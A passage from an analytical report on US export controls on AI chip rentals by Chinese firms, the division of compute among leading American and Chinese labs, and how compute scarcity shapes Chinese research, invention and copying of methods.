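The license requirement also applies when a data center changes its customers. An operator that imported chips for Malaysian companies needs a license before giving a Chinese company that much compute. Building the chips into foreign-made servers doesn't remove the requirement.

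Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until about February 17, 2027. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions." That seems to threaten their supply of new chips rather than their use of the ones they have, so an operator that already has all the chips it needs for a Chinese customer might continue without a license.

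The rule has several other weak points:

- It has an exception for commercial recommenders, the systems that choose which videos or products to show. ByteDance needs chips for TikTok's recommender, and the same chips can train language models.
- It depends on what the exporter knows about the customer. Tan notes that customers can hide behind shell companies, and that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers do.
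- It covers exports, so it probably doesn't reach chips that never leave the United States. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones.

The Remote Access Security Act would close that last gap by redefining exports to include remote access, which would give BIS authority over rentals inside and outside the United States. The House passed a version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and the House had passed a revised bill by May 2026. The bill wouldn't ban any rentals by itself, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

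The November rule took effect immediately, but it could also change, because BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be contested.

### Should the United States block rentals?

The simplest argument for blocking rentals is consistency. If the United States won't sell a chip to a Chinese lab because of what the lab could do with it, letting the lab rent the same chip in Malaysia defeats the purpose. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls.

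Blocking rentals would also greatly reduce Chinese compute, at least for a while. If China lost a third of its compute, the American advantage would grow by half. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States blocked rentals, stopped smuggling and withdrew its licenses for the H200, the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 would be 12 to one instead of six to one.

Supporters also expect that cutting off rentals would give the United States more bargaining power. An offer to sell H200s to Chinese companies isn't worth much as long as they can rent Blackwells, but Beijing might want the H200 more if they couldn't.

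Opponents of restricting these rentals to Chinese companies say American companies would lose revenue. Chinese customers are easier to replace when AI chips are scarce, but the risk of losing revenue is greater for smaller providers such as Aolani, which expanded for one customer. Southeast Asian governments also dislike American rules that apply to data centers in their countries.

Another argument for allowing rentals is that the American government could learn what Chinese labs are training, because American law lets it collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. This is a stronger reason to move the rentals to American providers than to allow them at Malaysian companies, where Chinese labs may have gone partly to avoid this kind of attention.

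Opponents used to argue that the United States could use the threat of a ban only once and should save it for a more dangerous moment. That argument is weaker now that the rule is in force, although the U.S. government can still grant licenses in exchange for concessions. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures within days, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need, and in 2025 it restricted rare earths in response to an expansion of the export controls.

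The most serious objection is that Chinese labs will turn to Huawei. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, already sees Huawei at the center of what remains of China's supply. More customers would give Huawei more money and more help with its software. But Huawei has more orders than it can fill, and it can't quickly get more memory or better factories. So in 2027, the labs that lose their rented chips mostly won't be able to replace them.

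Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 suggest how much this objection could matter later. If the United States lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud companies and China's chip industry grows slowly, the American advantage is five to one. If it enforces strict controls and China's chip industry still grows slowly, the advantage is 17 to one. But if strict controls make China's chip industry grow quickly, the advantage is again only five to one. In that case, the United States would have held a larger lead for a few years, and China would have ended up with a much stronger chip industry.

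## How compute is divided among labs

Pilz and Khan project that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 1.8 million B300e at the end of 2026, and that all Chinese companies together will have about 2 million, including chips they rent abroad. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a similar estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. No Chinese lab has all of China's compute, so the gap between individual labs is wider than the gap between the countries.

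### The five largest labs in each country

Pilz and Khan project that the five largest American labs will have an average of 1.37 million B300e each, compared with 130,000 for the five largest Chinese labs. That is a ratio of about 10 to one, with an 80 percent range of 6 to 18. This table also converts their figures to H100e at the 8-bit rate of 2.5:

| Lab | B300e, end of 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
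| OpenAI | 1.8 million | 4.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.8 million | 4.5 million |
| Average of the American top five | 1.37 million | 3.4 million |
| ByteDance's Seed team | 350,000 | 880,000 |
| Average of the Chinese top five | 130,000 | 330,000 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 88,000 |

Compute is unevenly divided among the top five Chinese labs. Seed, which makes the Doubao models partly on chips rented in Southeast Asia, has more than half of the five labs' total. The other four average about 75,000 B300e. OpenAI has five times as much compute as Seed and about 50 times as much as DeepSeek.

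The ratio between labs is higher than Pilz and Khan's national ratio of 8.1 because the top American labs have a larger share of their country's compute. Pilz and Khan's figures imply that the top five American labs have about 42 percent of the compute American companies use, while the top five Chinese labs have about 32 percent of China's. But most of the gap between labs comes from the gap between the countries. If the Chinese top five also had 42 percent, the ratio would fall only to about eight.

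Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By these estimates, DeepSeek will end 2026 with less compute than OpenAI had three years earlier, and the average leading Chinese lab will have a little less than OpenAI had two years earlier. Chinese models are only months behind, so the lag in compute doesn't produce an equally long lag in capability.

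### When memory bandwidth is the better measure

The American advantage in Pilz and Khan's projections is 6.2 to one when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. Bandwidth is the better measure for generating text, whether that text is answers for users or practice solutions for training. Arithmetic speed matters more for the main training run and for processing long documents. The more compute labs use to teach models to reason, the more the bandwidth ratio matters for research as well as for serving users.

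### How reliable the lab estimates are

The American figures have better evidence behind them than the Chinese ones. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Lab | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
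| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates which Nvidia chips that much power would run, given what Nvidia was selling at the time, and gets about 900 H100e per megawatt. As a check, it also makes an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and gets 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power.

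Google DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate because Google uses its chips for many other things. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and half of its AI compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work and models took up 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. Both shares are largely guesses. Meta's compute is hard to estimate for a similar reason, since Meta uses about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

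Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, because its researchers know the American industry better. Chinese companies also disclose less. Everlyn and colleagues point out that the biggest tenant of China's data centers doesn't file the annual report that American stock market rules require. An error of 20,000 B300e would barely change the estimate for OpenAI, but it would change DeepSeek's by more than half.

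### How much of the world's compute the top labs use

OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The range depends mainly on how long new chips take to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running and OpenAI had 11 percent of them; if it takes six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14 percent. The five American labs together probably used less than half of the working compute. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and scientific uses.

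The top labs can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of chips, by taking over compute that others use now. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX data center with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has nearly as much compute as the average leading Chinese lab will have at the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely reason rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026. Chinese labs that rent abroad have to compete with those two labs for the same chips.

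This kind of growth has a limit. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching about 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. Soon after that, they can't grow any faster than the world's supply.

If the labs ran out of other people's chips to use, that alone wouldn't slow them down very much. A lab that quadruples its compute every year doubles it every six months. Emberson calculated that the world's compute has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate doubling takes seven months. The labs would slow more if the world's supply also grew more slowly, which is likely at some point because annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI calculates that keeping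 up fourfold growth after the labs run out of other people's chips would require spending to more than double every year.

The top labs' share may not have risen in 2026. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have roughly four times as much compute by the end of the year. Pilz and Khan's figures imply 3.8 times as much for Anthropic but only 2.6 times as much for OpenAI. They also imply that the American top five will have about 31 percent of all chips sold, the same as a year earlier. This comparison is rough because the two sets of estimates use different methods.

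Chinese labs could also get more compute by taking over chips that other Chinese companies use. The top five labs have about a third of China's compute, so without any new chips they could at most triple what they have.

### Serving users or doing research

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. Serving therefore accounted for just over a quarter of the total in 2024, and it rose to about half in 2025. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold over the year, but based on these shares, its research compute only tripled, to roughly 900,000 H100e.

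ByteDance may face a harder choice than OpenAI between serving users and doing research, because it has a huge number of users and much less compute. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100e to serve around a billion users, or 870 H100e per million. Everlyn and colleagues report that Doubao has 345 million monthly users. If each needed as much compute as an OpenAI user, Doubao would need 300,000 H100e, or 120,000 B300e. If that came out of Seed's 350,000 B300e, 230,000 would be left for research. If Doubao's use then doubled while Seed's total compute stayed the same, serving would take 240,000 B300e and research compute would fall by more than half, to 110,000.

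The example probably overstates how much compute Doubao needs today. OpenAI's users include programmers and businesses that run models for hours, while most people ask a chatbot a few short questions. ChinaTalk estimated that 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e. But Doubao's needs will grow quickly if its users start giving it long tasks.

DeepSeek needs less compute to serve users because other companies run its published models for many of them. But even if DeepSeek used all its chips for research and OpenAI used only half of its own, OpenAI would still have about 26 times as much research compute.

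### Could China pool its compute?

If China put most of its chips into a single project, that project could have far more compute than any Chinese lab has now. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15 percent of the world's compute. In 2026 it starts to gather two-thirds of that, or 10 percent of the world's total, into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, so the Chinese project would have between half and two-thirds as much compute.

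AI Futures Project's figures for both countries now look too high. If the world has about 55 million H100e at the end of 2026, Pilz and Khan's projections give Chinese companies about 9 percent of it and OpenAI about 8 percent. If China pooled two-thirds of its compute, it would have about 1.3 million B300e, roughly three-quarters as much as OpenAI. That would bring China closer to the American leader than AI Futures Project expected, because American compute is also more divided than it assumed.

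The national project would have trouble getting 1.3 million B300e, which Pilz and Khan's figures imply is about as much as all the AI compute inside China. It would need every AI chip in the country, or it would have to include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A national project would be an obvious target for the American restrictions on those rentals.

China also needs chips to run its AI services. By ChinaTalk's method, fivefold growth in the use of AI in 2026 would raise the compute used to serve Chinese users to about 2.2 million H100e. That is over two-fifths of the compute Pilz and Khan expect Chinese companies to have, so too little would remain to give two-thirds to a national project.

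A merger of the five largest Chinese labs would be more realistic. It would have 650,000 B300e, nearly twice as much as Seed alone, and would reduce OpenAI's advantage over the largest Chinese developer from about five to one to less than three to one. But the labs are commercial rivals, and ByteDance would have to contribute more than half of the chips. Competition between them may also be useful, since a single project would have fewer chances to find a good idea. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese labs that take turns in the lead.

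Huawei and Nvidia chips are hard to combine in one training run. They need different software, and Huawei's chips would slow down Nvidia's faster ones unless engineers gave the Huawei chips less work. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the ratio to reach 17 by 2027. A pooled project would probably have to do its main training runs on Nvidia chips alone.

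The chips are also spread across many sites. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 data center facilities in China, run by over 60 companies, and the largest tenant leases only a fifth of the country's capacity. Housing 1.3 million B300e would take more than 30 sites the size of Huawei's Horinger data center.

Having compute spread across many sites would hinder a national project less than having it split among rival companies or different kinds of chips. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A national project could do its main training run at one or two large sites and most of its experiments elsewhere, because separate experiments don't need fast links to each other.

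AI Futures Project also assumed that American labs would hardly pool their compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic responded to a Chinese national project by combining their chips, they would have 3.6 million B300e, nearly three times what the Chinese project would have even with two-thirds of China's compute.

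## How a shortage of compute limits original research

Labs use most of their research compute to find out what works, and only a small part for the final training run that produces a released model. A lab with few chips can still do a large final run now and then, but it has much more trouble working out what to put into that run.

### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way for a model to keep track of a long document. The test that uses the least compute is to train two tiny models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. Most ideas fail at this point. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison with larger and larger models, because an improvement in a tiny model can disappear in a big one.

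The team also has to test successful changes together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of well-known improvements one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the compute needed would fall by a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together cut it by a factor of only 7.9.

Next, the lab does a few runs close to full size. Some fail because the model's errors suddenly increase during training, or because the finished model is no better than the previous one. The lab starts the final run only after these runs.

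The lab then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards its successful attempts at practice problems. This stage needs its own experiments. After Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users found that it couldn't write a working copy of the game Plants vs. Zombies. The company's founder, Tang Jie, explained in a talk translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) that it collected many programming environments for the model to practice in. Once a model is released, serving its users takes up chips that the lab could have used for the next one.

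A hypothetical example illustrates where a shortage of compute limits research. Suppose a full-size run takes 100 units of compute. A large lab tests 1,000 ideas at 0.1 units each, the best 100 at 1 unit each and the best ten at 10 units each, and it loses one full-size run to a fault. Each round of tests uses 100 units, as does the failed run. The final run uses another 100, which is a fifth of the project's total of 500.

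A lab with 50 units of compute could do everything at a tenth of its rival's scale. It would test just as many ideas, but its experimental and final models would be much smaller. Or it could put 40 units into the final run and keep 10 for experiments. Its final run would then be 40 percent as large as its rival's, but it could run only a fortieth as many experiments. It would also have no compute left for a second attempt, so it would be wise to stick to methods that someone else had already proved.

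A shortage of compute also slows research. A test that runs for two days on 10,000 chips takes 20 days on 1,000. If researchers need each result to design the next test, the lab with 10,000 chips finishes ten tests in the time the other lab finishes one.

Chinese labs may also pass up small improvements. After visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs, Azhar and Petrovic (2026) reported in *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* ("Chinese AI may be repeating Toyota's comeback against Detroit") that several labs adopt a change only if it raises efficiency by at least 20 percent. Ten changes that each add 5 percent would add 63 percent if they combined perfectly, but a lab needs many repeated runs to tell a 5 percent gain from chance. The rule may have other purposes, such as keeping the code simple, but it makes sense for a lab that lacks the compute for those runs.

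### What labs spend on experiments

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, a Shanghai lab that makes language and video models. Both Chinese companies had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each released model's final run from the operations it took, the speed of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The last two columns here follow from their figures:

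| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI outspent MiniMax by about 15 to one on final runs, which produced the released models, and 41 to one on everything else. Compared with Z.ai, the ratios were 18 to one and 24 to one. OpenAI's advantage was therefore larger in experiments than in final runs, especially over MiniMax.

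The difference is less certain than it looks in the table. By a very rough estimate, one video model took about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending, and without its video models the company's final-run share drops to about 12 percent. MiniMax may also have needed fewer experiments because it learned from other labs. "Everything else" includes generating training data and training unreleased models, as well as experiments. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

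The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. It comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, and Epoch AI doubled the research part because it assumed that OpenAI's accounts spread the cost over two years. But even without the doubling, final runs would have taken only about an eighth of the total.

The compute used in a model's final training run can be a poor guide to the total used to develop it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion.

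### Methods that save more in larger runs

A new method can save the same proportion of compute in every run, or it can save a larger proportion in larger runs. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested each saved less than half the compute, and the proportion didn't seem to depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, saved more in larger runs. It needed about an eighth of the compute of an older design, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and a 29th to reach a harder one.

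An early form of the Transformer gives an eightfold saving in compute at around 10¹⁵ operations and, by extrapolation, a 352-fold saving at 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. Between those two points, the saving grows a little less than twofold for every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose a new method's saving doubles with every tenfold increase:

| Operations in the run | Factor saved | Operations the old method would need |
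|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.75 | 0.75 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁴ | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 6 | 6 × 10²⁶ |

If a Chinese lab trains with 10²⁵ operations and an American lab with 10²⁶, the American lab has ten times as much physical compute. Once both adopt the method, it has 20 times as much effective compute, measured against the old method.

In the first row, a test with 10²³ operations, the method makes the model worse, so a lab without the compute for bigger tests will drop it. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, has said that his team checked ideas on a model with 1.8 billion weights because they couldn't run every experiment on one with 7 billion. With the same training text, a test on the smaller model takes about three-quarters less compute, but it makes a method like the one in the table easier to miss.

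Rich labs have also drawn wrong conclusions from small tests. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used fairly small runs to estimate how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text, and they recommended too little text. The mistake wasted almost no compute at the scales they tested. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it cut the compute needed at 2023 scales by a factor of 3.7.

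One study concludes that algorithmic progress has favored developers with more compute. It would be hard to attribute much of China's lag to this, though, because the small developers in the study are far smaller than any leading Chinese lab.

The compute shortage limits original research at Chinese labs, but only modestly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Kimi K3's final run was much closer in scale to the frontier than to the small end.

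The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The study stops at 2023 and doesn't test reinforcement learning or better training data. Nobody knows whether the next important method will help developers with more compute the most, as the Transformer did, or help everyone equally, as many small changes do.

### What Chinese lab leaders say

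At the Beijing summit on January 10, 2026, where Tang also spoke, Lin said that American labs put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute." He estimated a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years, and called that very optimistic.

Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) presented Lin's remarks as an explanation of how export controls help the United States. But in ChinaTalk's abridged translation, he talks about customers and doesn't mention the controls. Alibaba sells cloud computing and could give its researchers more chips if it turned customers away. Its shortage of research compute is therefore partly the result of a business decision, though a company with more chips wouldn't have to make that choice.

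Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, named chipmaking as a possible bottleneck but thought attitudes mattered more. He said Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. They are confident of reproducing anything someone has shown to be possible, but few want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows what will work. He also pointed out that OpenAI started on these things in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023, so some of the difference may be a matter of time.

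Caution may come partly from scarcity, since a failed bet uses up a larger share of a small lab's resources. Tang said at the summit that a failure could set a company back half a year. But Yao's account is a reason not to assume that Chinese labs would do the same research as OpenAI if they had the same chips.

According to meeting minutes that DeepSeek had not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that differences in talent, models and applications were all due to compute. He reportedly put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their compute. Zhang described the minutes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (July 23, 2026).

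Liang also said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as big as the largest ones, even if it spent all its new funding on compute. Those models use about 800 billion weights for each token, he said, compared with tens of billions in the best Chinese models.

That seems too strong. With the 35 trillion tokens Meituan used for LongCat 2.0, training such a model would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, seven times the estimate for Kimi K3. At the rate Tencent pays for rented chips in Japan, the final training run would cost around $80 million. If that were a tenth of the total, the whole project would cost $800 million, about a ninth of the $7.4 billion DeepSeek had just raised. Liang may have been thinking of much more training text, or of the cost of buying chips and serving the model afterward.

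Getting the chips is a bigger problem than paying for them. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. The final run alone would occupy all of them for about seven months, and the whole project would take about six years.

Chinese models are now large by total weights. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) ("DeepSeek, Zhipu and Kimi compete for room at the frontier") reports that ByteDance wants to build a model with 5 to 10 trillion weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. But training compute depends on how many weights a model uses for each token, and the estimate for K3's final run implies roughly 110 billion. If Liang's figure of 800 billion is right, the largest American models still use about seven times as many weights per token as K3. American labs don't publish this number, so his figure is hard to check.

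A writer for Understanding AI who visited Moonshot and other Chinese companies left convinced that compute shortages were holding them back, although Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, hadn't complained about chips in his earlier talk at the January summit, according to ChinaTalk's summary. He spent that talk on getting more out of each token.

A shortage of chips is a convenient excuse for any lab that is behind. Liang was also asking investors for money, and a lack of resources is a better pitch than a lack of ideas. Tang's remark that the gap with America might be widening is more credible, because Z.ai had listed its shares only days before and he had a reason to sound optimistic. But he was talking about the gap in general, not about compute. Liang's remarks probably weren't meant for the public. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported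 that, days after the remarks spread online, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its second funding round.

Liang also seems to have contradicted himself. The Low Down published a translation of what appears to be the same meeting, in which he says exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He compares it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. He also says that DeepSeek trails in high-quality labeled data mainly because it started late, and that more money or chips wouldn't speed up its progress there. Half of its core researchers were labeling data at the time.

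Both claims can be true if they are about different stages of research. A lab needs few chips to think of a new approach to continual learning and try it on a tiny model, but many to find out whether the approach works in a leading model.

### Inventions that save compute

Some argue that a shortage of compute forces labs to be inventive. Lin said that rich labs waste chips on training that turns out to be useless, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and computing systems together. Azhar and Petrovic compare Chinese labs to Toyota, which learned to make better cars more cheaply because it was short of resources.

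DeepSeek's best-known invention of this kind is multi-head latent attention (MLA). As a model writes, it stores information about all the earlier text so that it doesn't have to process that text again. In a long conversation, this store can fill much of a chip's memory. MLA keeps a compressed version and expands it when needed. Azhar and Petrovic report that it shrinks the store by 93 percent, so the same memory can hold about 14 times as much text. That lowers the cost of serving users and of generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning, but it does little to reduce the cost of the main training run.

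DeepSeek also simplified reinforcement learning. The usual method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. The main model then learns from attempts that beat the prediction. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model try the same problem several times and replaces the prediction with the average result. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. This saves the memory the second model would take up, but the lab has to generate several attempts at every problem.

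Moonshot saved memory by training Kimi K2 Thinking to work with most of its weights rounded to 4 bits. Rounding the weights after training usually makes a model less accurate, so Moonshot imitated the rounding during the last stage of training so that the model would adjust to it. Four-bit weights take up half the space of 8-bit ones, so a chip that spends most of its time reading weights from memory can generate text up to twice as fast.

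Yang described two other savings at the summit. A training method called Muon let Moonshot's models learn as much from half as many tokens, and a technique called QK-Clip kept training stable for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. QK-Clip matters for a small lab because it makes an expensive failed run less likely. Moonshot's next design, Kimi Linear, was six to ten times as fast as the standard design, according to ChinaTalk's summary.

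### Do larger labs gain as much?

These inventions narrow the gap between labs only if they help the smaller lab more. Epoch AI argues that they mostly don't, because a richer lab can adopt them too. If both labs halve the compute they need, a tenfold advantage in compute is still tenfold. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, and MLA spread through the Chinese industry within a year. American labs can read the same papers but keep many of their own methods secret.

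Methods that reduce the compute needed to serve customers are an exception, and they could matter a lot for companies like Alibaba. Suppose Alibaba uses 80 percent of its compute to serve customers, OpenAI uses 50 percent, and both use the rest for research. A method that halves the compute needed for serving would raise research from 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's compute, and from 20 to 60 percent of Alibaba's. OpenAI would have one and a half times as much research compute as before and Alibaba three times as much, so the ratio of OpenAI's research compute to Alibaba's would fall by half.

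The 80 percent figure is only a guess at what Lin meant by "the vast majority," and the benefit would last only until customers responded to lower prices by using more, which they probably would. But MLA and 4-bit weights both make serving cheaper, so they may have helped Chinese labs' research more than Epoch AI's argument implies.

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from their compute as scaling laws would predict. This is weak evidence that the labs are inventing new methods. Azhar and Petrovic also estimate that China has about as much compute for training as the United States had in mid-2023, but a lab with that much compute can use methods from 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the main training run become three times as efficient every year. Two years of ordinary progress would then make training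 on the same chips nine times as efficient, whether or not Chinese labs invented the methods. Some of the efficiency may also come from learning from other labs' models.

Scarcity also seems to encourage some kinds of invention more than others. Epoch AI suggests that labs with little compute take more risks on unproven algorithms, because a small run wastes less if it fails. Yao described nearly the opposite. The record fits a mixture of the two. DeepSeek and Moonshot have taken risks to make known kinds of models cheaper, while the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. Those two companies had the most compute, but they also started earlier and could hire almost anyone, so compute was not necessarily the reason.

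### Can researchers replace chips?

If good researchers can make up for missing experiments, a Chinese lab could overcome a compute shortage by hiring more of them. Economists measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means they are easily interchangeable, while a σ of zero means they only work in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks.

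*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its two models give opposite answers. The first measures compute in operations, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. Labs shifted toward compute, and the resulting σ is 2.58. But frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near frontier size became more expensive, even as each operation became cheaper. The second model counts these experiments instead of operations, and its σ is about zero.

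A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose researchers (L) and compute (K) matter equally and combine into research effort by the economists' standard formula:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table compares a lab that has a tenth of its rival's compute with that rival:

| σ | Research effort with equally many researchers | Researchers needed to match the rival |
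|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | 10% | No number is enough |

At an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, a Chinese lab might be able to make up for scarce compute by hiring more researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the same payroll could hire roughly two or three times as many people. They would have to be equally good, though, and many of the best leave for American labs.

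The estimates can't settle the question. They rest on 27 observations, at most two of them from DeepSeek, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if that proportion changed. A 2026 review by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's findings inconclusive.

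The zero estimate still seems closer to the truth for the late stages of research. Talented researchers can save compute early on by choosing better ideas and designing better small tests, but someone still has to do a large run if a method's value appears only at that scale.

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and measuring their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Answers from managers at Alibaba and OpenAI would be better evidence of how much the shortage slows Chinese research than anything their leaders have said in public.

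## Copying methods and training on rivals' outputs

A lab that can't run many experiments can use what other labs have learned. It can reproduce a method another lab has shown to work, build on a model another lab has published, or train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

### Reproducing a known method

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first major reasoning model, in September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to do this, but gave few other details. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, in January 2025, and several other labs followed within months. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

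Labs had been trying many ways to make models reason, and the followers mainly learned from o1 which method worked well enough to justify the compute. DeepSeek still needed a strong base model, many problems with answers a computer could check, and a form of reinforcement learning that stayed stable in a large model.

It's hard to tell how much compute DeepSeek saved by copying o1's method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, but most of the compute in both figures went into the base models. R1 is built on DeepSeek V3, which took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. If the chips ran at a third of their 16-bit speed, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or more than four-fifths of R1's total. The tenfold difference therefore comes mostly from the gap between V3 and OpenAI's base model, and copying o1 didn't reduce the compute needed to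 train V3. DeepSeek did avoid the experiments that OpenAI had run to find the method, but OpenAI hasn't published how many there were.

In a cleaner example from biology, a small team of academics who knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came close to reproducing it within seven months. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The academics' program scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and by Epoch AI's estimate it took about half as much compute.

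A lab that copied perfectly would need no experiments and could spend all its research compute on final training runs. Z.ai and MiniMax spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on other things, much of it on experiments. Even a lab that knew exactly what to do on the day a rival's model came out would lag by the time it took to train its own, which might be three months in Epoch AI's example.

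### Building on open models

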